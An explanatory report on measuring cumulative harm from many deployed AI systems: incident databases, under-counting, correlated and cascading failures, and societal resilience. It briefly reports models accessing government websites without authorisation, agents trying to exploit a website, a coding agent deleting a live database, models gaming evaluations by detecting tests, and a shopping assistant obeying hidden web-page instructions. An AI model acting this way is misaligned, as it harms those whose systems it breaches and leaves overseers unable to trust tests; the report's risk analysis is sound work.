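# Cumulative harms from many deployed AI systems and society's capacity to absorb them

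## What cumulative harm and societal resilience mean

Cumulative harm from artificial intelligence is the total effect of many separate harms, including effects that arise only because the harms occur together or in succession. Researchers who study it draw as much on disaster planning and public health as on computer science, because they ask how much harm a society can absorb while its hospitals, courts and payment systems keep working.

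In an example with invented figures, a clerk in a benefits office asks a chatbot to draft a letter refusing a claim. The draft gives the claimant 30 days to appeal, but the law allows 60. The clerk knows the rule and corrects the number before posting the letter, which takes a minute. But suppose 4,000 offices use the same chatbot in the same week, and every draft has the same wrong deadline. If nine in ten offices catch the mistake, 400 do not, and if each of those sends 50 letters, 20,000 people receive the wrong deadline.

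Say a quarter of them ring the appeals line. The line normally gets 3,000 calls a week and has staff for 4,000, but that week it gets 8,000. So 4,000 callers have to wait, including some whose own letters were correct. They wait only because the errors came all at once. Spread over a year, the same 5,000 extra calls would come to fewer than 100 a week, which the staff could easily handle.

### Harm, incidents and harm that keeps coming

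In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) trace harm from the development of an AI capability, through its spread and use, to an "initial harm" and then a wider impact. They define an initial harm, roughly, as an event that by default makes somebody worse off or violates one of their rights. "By default" means that an event can count as a harm even if a later remedy may spare the person the loss. In the benefits example, the initial harm is the arrival of the wrong letter, and the impact is a missed appeal and perhaps months of lost income. If the office sends out corrections on Friday, it prevents most of the impact, although the initial harm has already happened.

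An AI incident is a recorded event in which the use, misuse or failure of an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The clerk's corrected draft would count as a near miss if someone recorded it, but a clerk who fixes a number in a minute has little reason to record it. Incident counts are therefore lower than the number of errors.

The appeals line has room for 1,000 extra calls a week, so it clears its backlog of 4,000 in four more weeks. If a new wave of wrong letters comes every five weeks, the line can keep up indefinitely. If one comes every three weeks, the backlog peaks at 4,000, then 6,000, then 8,000, and keeps growing, though no wave is larger than the first. This is chronic harm, which recurs or continues so that recovery from one instance overlaps with the next. The line has exceeded its absorptive capacity, the rate and amount of harm an institution or society can handle while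 its essential functions continue. Rate and amount are separate limits here, so the line can handle a single wave of 5,000 calls but not an average of more than 1,000 extra calls a week.

All 400 offices failed for the same reason, so this is a common-cause failure. If people who miss their appeals then fall behind on rent, and so many turn to the housing office that it becomes backlogged too, the result is a cascade, in which one failure causes others.

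### Attackers, malfunctions and ordinary use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts, with advisers whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by where they come from. Its authors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), separate malicious use, where somebody intends the harm, from malfunctions, where a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Their remaining category is "systemic risks", which arise from the way AI changes people's behaviour, organisations or social structures. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for something else, namely risks specific to the most capable models, so it pays to check which sense an author has in mind.)

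Bernardi and colleagues' example of malicious use is a criminal who automates spear phishing, which uses deceptive emails tailored to each victim to try to get into a company's systems.

AI malfunctions can cause harm without any criminal involvement. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026. This happened during internal training and evaluation, so the harm reached outsiders while OpenAI was still working on the models.

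Harm from ordinary use is the hardest of these to see, because everyone involved may be behaving sensibly. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions that hand over more and more decisions to AI because each handover looks efficient, until nobody can oversee the important ones. According to the accumulative risk hypothesis, many small harms of this sort can slowly weaken institutions until they fail, but this is disputed.

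Attacks, malfunctions and harms from ordinary use need different remedies. Attackers change their methods in response to defences, whereas one repair can fix a malfunction in every copy of a system, provided the developer still controls the copies. Harm from ordinary use may have no culprit and no fault to repair, only a practice that has become too common. Some events fit more than one category. When a fraudster hides instructions in a web page and someone's shopping assistant follows them, the event is both an attack and a failure of the system to do what its user wanted, but an assessor must count it only once.

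### How much AI is in use in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September 2026, the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. In February, Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems, across all companies, at 700 million or more.

Most of those people type questions and read answers. But an AI agent takes actions over many steps, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little human direction. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in August 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga's (2026) Associated Press report, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. Muse helps people shop, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's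 Muse*. The number of accounts overstates use, though. About three weeks earlier, a little over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal Meta data cited in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

The best running series on AI use by businesses comes from a US Census Bureau survey sent to 200,000 firms every two weeks. In the round covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of firms used AI, up from 17.3% in early November 2025, according to figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The rate is much higher among big firms. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated a recent average of 40.7% for those with 250 or more staff. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI in producing goods and services to AI in any business function. Measured adoption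 then jumped from about 10% to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment*. The new wording caused that jump, so a longer trend that includes it would overstate the growth in AI use.

Other surveys give very different numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Adoption percentages are imperfect for judging cumulative harm because they count a firm where one person tidies up emails with AI the same as a firm where a chatbot drafts every refusal letter. The load on society depends on how many consequential actions pass through AI with nobody checking them. No public series measures that directly, so assessors have to work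 from survey figures like these.

### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms that threaten its systems.

Resisting a shock means making it less likely or less severe before it happens. A bank does this when it requires a code from the customer's phone as well as a password, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to get into the account. Absorbing a shock means keeping essential things going while it lasts, as a grocer does by taking cash when the card reader fails. Recovering means returning to normal afterwards, for example by restoring family photographs from a spare drive after a laptop dies. Adapting means changing something so that the next shock does less damage, such as having the sockets moved a metre up the wall after a flood.

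In the benefits example, resistance would be an automatic check of every deadline against the law, and absorption would be borrowing staff for the phone line. Recovery would come through correction letters and extended deadlines. Adaptation would be leaving the deadline out of the chatbot's draft and filling it in from a database.

Not every definition includes all four. The *International AI Safety Report*'s own glossary leaves out "resist", and Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for the capacity to adapt, meaning a society's ability to keep spotting risks, choosing responses and checking whether the responses work. A country that blocks nearly every attack but collapses when one gets through looks resilient only if the definition includes blocking attacks.

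Recovery in one place can also depend on recovery elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but Bengio and colleagues recount that road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights continued to be delayed. Someone assessing the airports alone would have overestimated how well they had recovered.

How well these measures work against AI harms is mostly unknown. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about the effectiveness of most of them, and drew their examples from older, non-AI precedents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless made resilience a fourth pillar of safety research, alongside risk assessment, trustworthy development and control, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction show prevention alone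 to be insufficient. Both documents treat resilience as part of defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. Yoshua Bengio had a leading part in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

How much resilience a society needs depends partly on the offence–defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders in a given domain. For example, a tool that finds software flaws can help either side, and the balance depends on whether defenders patch the flaws before attackers use them.

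It also depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so the developer cannot withdraw them. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in leading AI systems and its wide availability, during which a society can prepare. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models trail the leading ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, which gives a rough idea of the buffer's length.

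### Why testing one model cannot reveal the total

Developers' pre-release tests are useful because they give assessors some idea of what a model can do and how often it goes wrong. But the total harm also depends on how many systems are running, how they affect one another, and what kind of society they run in.

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 prompts (an invented rate). A tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing one. But if 1.2 billion people each send one prompt in a week, about 12,000 of them will get a dangerous answer.

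Risk can similarly accumulate across releases. Many developers and policymakers think in terms of marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Each addition may be small enough to accept, but Bengio and colleagues warn that successive additions can compound into a large increase in total risk. As an invented example, if each release raises successful fraud by 3%, twenty releases raise it by about 81%. Nobody would have approved the full 81% rise, because the baseline for judging each release would already include the effects of the previous ones.

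The effects of interactions between agents are harder to quantify. A shopping agent might buy extra medicine when stocks look low, which is sensible for one household. A hundred thousand agents reading the same stock figures could empty the shelves in an afternoon, and a laboratory test of one agent would not reveal the problem. Responsibility for such agents is also spread across developers, the firms that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects. The Singapore document concludes that no single actor can ensure agents' reliability, and presumably none can see their combined effect either.

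Harm also depends on the society around the model. The wrong deadline did no damage in the office with an experienced clerk. The same model with the same error rate does far more damage in an office that has let its experienced clerks go, and a chatbot that is usually right gives managers a reason to let them go. So the harm per error can rise after release even if the model doesn't change.

The tests have also become less dependable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so pre-release testing could miss a dangerous capability.

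### What an assessor has to find out

Deciding whether a society can absorb the cumulative harm from AI systems requires answering several questions, roughly in this order, because the later answers draw on the earlier ones.

1. How many harms are happening, of what kinds, and how many never reach the records?
2. How do failures combine when many systems share a model, a supplier or a weakness?
3. Are small harms weakening the institutions that would have to deal with large ones?
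4. How much can the country absorb, and what limit on the total follows?
5. Which layers of defence stand in the way, and would they fail together?
6. Can essential services keep running while the damage continues?
7. Which measures would show whether defence is growing faster than attack?
8. What do those measures show for cyberattacks, fraud and biological threats?
9. How much of the resulting verdict rests on evidence, and how much on assumption?

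## Counting the harms

If 400 benefits offices send letters with the same wrong deadline, a newspaper would probably report one scandal, an auditor might count 400 failed checks, and claimants would open 20,000 wrong letters. Each number is correct, but an assessor can't compare two agencies by counting scandals at one and letters at the other.

### Setting up the record

The unit of counting therefore has to be chosen first. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining it with a single question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. For the letters, the question might be how many of the claimants whose refusal letters a chatbot drafted received a wrong deadline in a given week. Calculating a rate requires both the number of letters with a wrong deadline and the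 total number the chatbot drafted. Public tallies of AI incidents usually include only the number of incidents, not the total.

The rest of the record can be a plain table. Here is one for the invented benefits example, assuming each of the 4,000 offices sent 50 letters.

| Column | What goes in it | Entry for the wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The single event to count | One wrong letter reaching one person (20,000 rows) |
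| Severity | What the person lost, or nearly lost | A missed appeal for some, a phone call for others |
| Victim | Who bore the harm, whether or not they used the system | Claimants, who never touched the chatbot |
| Cause | Attack, malfunction or ordinary use, plus a code for any shared fault | Malfunction, with one code for all 20,000 rows |
| AI's role | What the AI did, and how anybody knows | It wrote the date, as the saved drafts confirm |
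| Exposure | Everyone who could have suffered the harm | 200,000 letters |

An assessor can use the shared code to count the same table as 20,000 harms or as one fault. Near misses also need a flag, because definitions of an AI incident differ. The working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them, but as of July 2025 the field had not agreed on a definition.

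The cause of an incident is hard to classify consistently. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, with two people working independently. On a random 150 of them, the coders' agreement about the kind of harm scored 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement about how the system had failed scored 0.67. The conventional bar for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the team treats its findings about failures as provisional. These coders were trained and used the same codebook, so cause statistics that merge several organisations' coding deserve even less trust.

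### Where the reports come from

Without a systematic reporting scheme, assessors have to piece the record together from sources that serve other purposes.

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in November 2020, collects press reports of harms and near misses. Its editors number each case and research it, so the entries are detailed. But *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which matched 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, notes that databases built on press reports miss whatever the press misses and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

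The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly high-income countries, runs a much bigger list that relies much less on human readers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the list draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It calls an event that led to harm an "incident" and one that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard", so anyone counting harms has to exclude the hazards first. The hazards can be very remote. Entries in the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* for 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset values might collapse by up to $500 trillion, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

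Crime and fraud statistics capture the volume of harm better than press reports do, because they include complaints that no journalist covered. But they can miss AI's role. A mother who pays a ransom after hearing her daughter's voice on the phone may never learn that software produced the voice, in which case her complaint is recorded as ordinary extortion.

Developers' threat reports can fill part of that gap because developers can see what criminals do with their accounts. Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing, which the recipients of the emails could hardly have known. But developers choose what to publish, and they can see only what happens on their own services, not what people do with open-weight models on their own machines.

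Mandatory reports have so far added little to public knowledge, though they ought to be the best source because the law can compel companies to report what they know. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems and the most capable general-purpose models, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two kinds of report go to different authorities and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law applies to a handful of leading developers and covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. New York's similar law starts in 2027. Neither state's law requires public disclosure, and as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports. Australia may be next. After the June intrusion by OpenAI's models, its prime minister announced a regulator that will demand rapid incident reports, according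 to a November entry in the OECD monitor.

### What the totals show

The AI Incident Database is growing faster than it was a year ago.

| Period | New entries | Per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 | 34 | Atherton |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | 36 | Atherton |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 36 | Atherton |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 49 | Atherton |
| August–mid-November 2026 | about 210 | about 60 | AI Incident Database |

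The last row is inferred from the numbering, which had reached 1828 by mid-November. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index 2026, reports that the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

The table counts entries by when editors added them, and many of the events are older, so its 75% rise does not show that harm rose by 75%. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton, who compiles the quarterly reviews, explains that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led him to work backwards through the local press. The resulting cluster of Kosovo entries reflects his search as well as events there. Such searches make the database fairer to small countries, but they can also raise the count in a quarter when nothing got worse.

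The OECD's monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December, up from 18,935 three weeks earlier. That is close to 30 a day, the average given in its methodology. In September, the total shown on the OECD page fell by nearly 600 in about two days, from about 17,629 around the 14th to about 17,048 around the 16th. Merging duplicates or reclassifying entries could explain the fall, but a drop in harm could not, because the total is cumulative. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Tracking this share helps avoid mistaking growth in AI coverage for growth in harm, though it measures news coverage rather than how often a use of AI goes wrong.

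The problem was more extreme when Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. But three of the 12 were composites, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users, and the 12 together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Entries rose sixfold, while recorded harms rose at least five-thousandfold. Neither figure is a believable estimate of how much more dangerous chatbots became in a year. The biggest change was probably the publication of user numbers.

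### Six mechanisms, and whether capability matters

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how harm came about in more than 200 incidents. It identifies six mechanisms, three of intentional harm and three of unintentional harm.

- Harm by design: the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose, such as an app that makes fake nude images.
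- Misuse: a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions, as when forum users cloned celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings.
- Attacks on AI systems: an attacker makes the system itself misbehave or leak data.
- AI failures: the system makes errors or produces biased output. In Arkansas an algorithm for allocating home care miscalculated for more than 19% of the people in the programme.
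- Failures of human oversight: the people who should catch errors approve them. Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test for British visas as suspicious, and reviewers still went on to rule more than half of the tests invalid.
- Integration harm: a system does its job but damages the setting around it. Chicago's gunfire detectors led to about 70 police dispatches a day, and officers then reached emergency callers more slowly.

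The Chicago case matters most for cumulative harm, because the detectors used up capacity the city needed for other emergencies. A list based on press reports is also likely to miss such cases, as Hoffmann warns. In a random sample of 200 incidents, she found AI failures in 89, more than any other mechanism. In another 48, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one.

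Her most quoted finding is that the risk of harm correlates "only weakly with model capabilities". She bases this on a pattern in her cases and didn't calculate a correlation, which would be difficult because outsiders often can't tell which model a system runs on. Many of the harms came from narrow, single-purpose systems, such as a program that gave Starbucks staff erratic shifts. Weak systems therefore do a lot of damage, but the incident lists can't show whether they do as much per use as strong ones, because they don't record how often people used either kind.

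Jiao and colleagues' findings give some support to her view. In the incidents they studied, harm to children was associated more often with misuse, poor governance and unsuitable deployment than with defects in the model.

Does the finding survive 2026? By number of entries, mostly yes. Of the 148 entries added between May and July, Atherton put 64 under scams, political influence and synthetic sexual abuse, where a convincing fake is often all that the culprit needs. Only 11 concerned AI agents, cybersecurity and related misuse. In the previous three months the comparable figure was 12 of 109. (Atherton warns against reading such groupings as frequencies, and several agent incidents from late July missed his cutoff.)

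The finding looks shakier when incidents are separated by type of harm. In one of the entries from early 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database while working on a test version, according to Atherton. In December the OECD monitor listed an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations and compromised 125,000 documents. An agent can delete a live database only if it is capable enough for someone to trust it with live systems, and an attacker needs fewer skilled people when a model can carry out more of the intrusion. So capability is still a poor guide to how many incidents get recorded, but it increasingly determines which incidents are possible. An assessor who took Hoffmann's sentence as a forecast and watched only the cheap fakes would miss the category in which a single event can do the most harm.

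A proper test would need every record to name the model, but even careful reporters sometimes leave it out. When AI agents in a safety test tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, Epoch's report in the AI Incident Database named no models or developers because Epoch had not verified which were involved.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Two overlapping lists of incidents can be used to estimate the total number of incidents. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

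Suppose, with invented figures, that list A has 400 incidents, list B has 300, and 60 appear in both. List B therefore contains 60 of A's 400, or 15%. If B catches 15% of all incidents, and not just of A's, then its 300 are 15% of the total:

400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The two lists together hold 640 different incidents (400 + 300 − 60), so about 1,360 of the estimated 2,000 went unrecorded. Chance alone could make the estimate of 2,000 too high or too low by roughly 400.

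The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that being on list A makes an incident no more likely to be on list B. Real lists break this assumption because they draw on the same newspapers. Suppose there are 5,000 incidents and the press covers 2,000 of them. List A includes a fifth of the covered incidents (400), list B includes 15% (300), and by chance 60 are on both. The formula again gives 2,000, but this is an estimate of the incidents the press covered, and it leaves out the other 3,000.

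Uneven press coverage makes the problem worse, because a story that ran in fifty papers is likely to be on both lists, while one that got only a paragraph in a local weekly is likely to be on neither. If widely covered stories raise the overlap to 120, the estimate falls to 1,000.

Another common mistake instead inflates the estimate. If the lists give the same event different titles and the assessor misses 20 of the 60 matches, the overlap shrinks to 40 and the estimate rises to 3,000. The assessor therefore needs to match events carefully and apply the same definition to both lists before comparing them. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are a poor pair because both depend on news and one includes hazards. Either would be better paired with a list that doesn't rely on journalism, such as a regulator's complaint files. The result from two press-based lists is best treated as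 a minimum, and only if the matching is sound.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, and reporting that as a finding in itself.

### Separating more harm from more use

Suppose reports of harm from a chatbot double in a year, from 1,000 to 2,000, while its users increase by half, from 100 million to 150 million (these figures are also invented). Reports per million users then rise by one third, from 10 to 13.3.

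If harms doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 while the number of users grew by 50%, user growth would account for 500 of the additional harms, and something else would account for the other 500. A headline saying that harm had doubled would leave out the effect of growth, while a developer who attributed the increase to growth would explain only half of it.

Reported harms per user can rise without the chatbot becoming more dangerous. Perhaps 30% of harms led to a report in the first year, and 40% did in the second, after a well-publicised lawsuit. Then the true number of harms went from about 3,330 to 5,000, which is 33 per million users in both years, and the whole rise in the reported rate came from more reporting. Or perhaps each person used the chatbot a third more often, in which case the rate per use stayed flat. An assessor can't choose between these explanations without outside evidence,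 such as a survey that asks people whether they suffered a harm and whether they told anyone.

Mengesha and colleagues sort such trends into categories. If exposure and harm per exposure are both growing, they call the situation "escalating". If exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls, they call it "mitigating", because safeguards seem to be working. These categories are sensible for judging a product, but they can mislead someone judging a society's capacity to absorb harm. If use doubles and the rate of harm falls by a quarter, total harm still rises by half, and the people who handle appeals have to deal with that larger total. Assessors should keep both figures, using the rate to see whether the technology is getting safer and the total to see whether institutions can cope.

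### Duplicates, misplaced blame and harms without a date

The same event can enter a list twice. On 1 December the OECD's monitor had one entry for the Canadian breach and another that combined it with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are also likely to be listed as a separate event, so long-running scandals get extra entries.

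A single entry can also greatly understate the harm. The AI Incident Database assigns one incident number to a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Removing duplicates without also counting victims makes the total less accurate.

Attribution errors are harder to spot, because the word "AI" attracts coverage. One December entry in the OECD's monitor concerns South Korean parole records in which people uncovered masked personal data using AI tools "and simple copy-paste methods". If copying and pasting was enough, AI hardly caused the exposure. A November entry counts 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an AI incident, although the company was outsourcing the work to Accenture in India as part of a wider modernisation. Some of those jobs may have gone because of AI, but nobody can tell from the announcement how many. It helps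 to ask what would have happened without the AI, and to grade the answer as confirmed, probable or alleged. The AI Incident Database's editors do something like this when they write "reportedly" or "purportedly" in a title, but anyone who adds up the entries loses that qualification.

The opposite error is at least as likely, and no list can reveal it: AI played a part and nobody noticed.

Some harms don't happen on a particular day. Hoffmann's study excludes the effects of over-reliance on AI in education and of AI companions on people's relationships, because they rarely show up as single incidents. When such harms do reach an incident list, it is often through a lawsuit. At the start of December, the OECD's monitor recorded one by parents from eight American states, who allege that Google's Gemini in school software erodes critical thinking and makes cheating easier. If the parents are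 right, the harm has built up over many lessons and across many pupils, yet it appears as one incident with the date of the news. To check their claim, an assessor would have to test what pupils can do without the software, year after year, rather than rely on incident lists.

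## Estimating how failures combine across many systems

Even a complete count of past incidents gives only an average, but an emergency service has to cope with its worst weeks. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 benefits offices each run an AI system with a 1% chance of breaking down in any week, and a central team has to visit every office where that happens. The team would make an average of 10 visits a week. The number of visits in a bad week would depend on whether the breakdowns are independent, share a cause or cause one another.

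### Independent failures

Failures are independent when one office's breakdown doesn't change the odds of another's. That is a fair assumption for local causes, such as a clerk pasting in the wrong file. The variance of the weekly number of failures is then Np(1 − p), where N is the number of systems and p is each system's chance of failing in a given week. Here the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 3, which is roughly how far a typical week is from the average. A team staffed for 20 visits a week would fall short about once in 13 years.

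Planning gets easier as the number of offices grows. With 10,000 offices, the average rises tenfold, to 100, but the standard deviation rises only to about 10. A planner who wants a margin of three standard deviations needs about 30% more staff than the average week requires, compared with nearly 100% more for 1,000 offices.

### Failures that strike together

If the offices use the same model or the same cloud supplier, their breakdowns will tend to come in the same week. The variance becomes

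Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two systems. It is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when the systems always fail together. The formula adds up a variance of p(1 − p) for each of the N systems, and then a further ρp(1 − p) for each system paired with each of the N − 1 others. A thousand systems make 999,000 such pairings, which is why a small ρ can matter so much.

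ρ may be easier to understand as a change in probability. Once one system has failed, the chance that another has failed too is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, that chance is 10.9% instead of 1%.

| ρ | Chance that a second system has failed, given one failure | Standard deviation, 1,000 systems (average 10) | Average plus three standard deviations | Standard deviation, 10,000 systems (average 100) |
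|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 4 | 23 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10 | 41 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 32 | 105 | 315 |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, so an assessor who looks only at averages can't distinguish a team that needs staff for 19 visits from one that needs staff for 105. Pooling staff across regions also stops working at ρ = 0.1, because ten times as many offices have ten times the standard deviation, and regions that promise to lend each other staff will all need them in the same week. Even a ρ of 0.001 doubles the variance for 1,000 systems, although it raises a system's chance of failing when another has failed only from 1% to 1.1%, a difference few studies could detect.

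The standard deviation is still not enough for planning, because very different patterns can share it. In one pattern, no offices fail in ten weeks out of eleven, and about 109 fail in the eleventh. In another, about nine offices fail in an ordinary week, and all 1,000 fail together about once in 19 years. Both have p = 1% and ρ = 0.1. A bigger team would cope with the first pattern, but no affordable team could visit 1,000 offices at once, so in the second the offices need a fallback they can run themselves, such as paper forms.

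An assessor with good records can estimate ρ by dividing the observed variance by Np(1 − p), subtracting 1, and then dividing the result by N − 1. If weekly failures average 10 with a standard deviation of 8, ρ is about 0.005. But the records only reflect shared faults that have already caused failures. In the 19-year pattern, a year of records has a 95% chance of containing no sign of the shared fault. A list of what the systems have in common (the model, the supplier, the date of the last update) is therefore useful even when the measured correlation is zero.

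### Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry, borrowed from farming, is that one shock could make them all fail together, as a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

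In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. If both use the algorithm, they have the same list, and the firm that hires second takes the next name on it. With separate evaluators, the second firm gets a fresh judgement of who is best among the people left. They show that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to use, whatever the other does. But when both use it, their hires are worse overall than if both had kept their evaluators.

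A shared algorithm that is accurate enough will still outperform the evaluators, so the theorem doesn't imply that every shared algorithm is harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It doesn't settle the question for several other models of monoculture.

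Overall welfare can hide what happens to particular people. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues asked whether monoculture leads to "outcome homogenization", in which the same person gets the same result everywhere. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues tested this in a follow-up, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), using nine commercial systems for text, images and speech from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. According to Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), when one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the others already classified correctly.

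Those systems are now old, but language models show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, p will fall and ρ will rise as models improve, and bad weeks will become rarer but not much milder.

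The 60% applies only to cases where both models are wrong, so it is not a value of ρ, which depends on how often they are wrong together. The 33% baseline is also low, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead estimate the chance of agreement from other models' answers to the same questions. They measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well pairs of their responses compress together. Pairs of models that wrote more differently also shared fewer wrong answers, though the association was modest. Groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

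*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which mixing models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half of what would be expected if failures were independent. Buying models from three companies therefore does not make their failures independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measures this for forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77. Dividing 3 by the bracket in the variance formula, [1 + 2 × 0.77], shows that the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. That estimate is probably too low. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster miss in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from the unpredictability of events rather than from shared flaws.

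Copies of the same model are even more alike. In experiments for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started on a shared programming project at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When agents had to share a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

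Correlation can also help some people while it harms others. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. But when each firm could hire only one person, using the same model at every firm gave the applicants who found work jobs they liked better, because those ranked highest got several offers and could choose among them. An assessor who counts only the applicants who were hired would miss those whom every firm rejected.

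None of these studies measures ρ for breakdowns in working offices, so it makes sense to run the calculation with several values, as in the table, and to assume a value close to 1 for faults inside a model that everyone shares.

### Failures that cause more failures

When failures spread, the number to estimate is R, the average number of further failures that each one directly causes. One initial failure causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on, so the expected size of the whole cascade is

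S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

The terms after the 1 add up to R times the whole sum S, so S = 1 + RS. This gives S = 1/(1 − R) as long as R is below 1.

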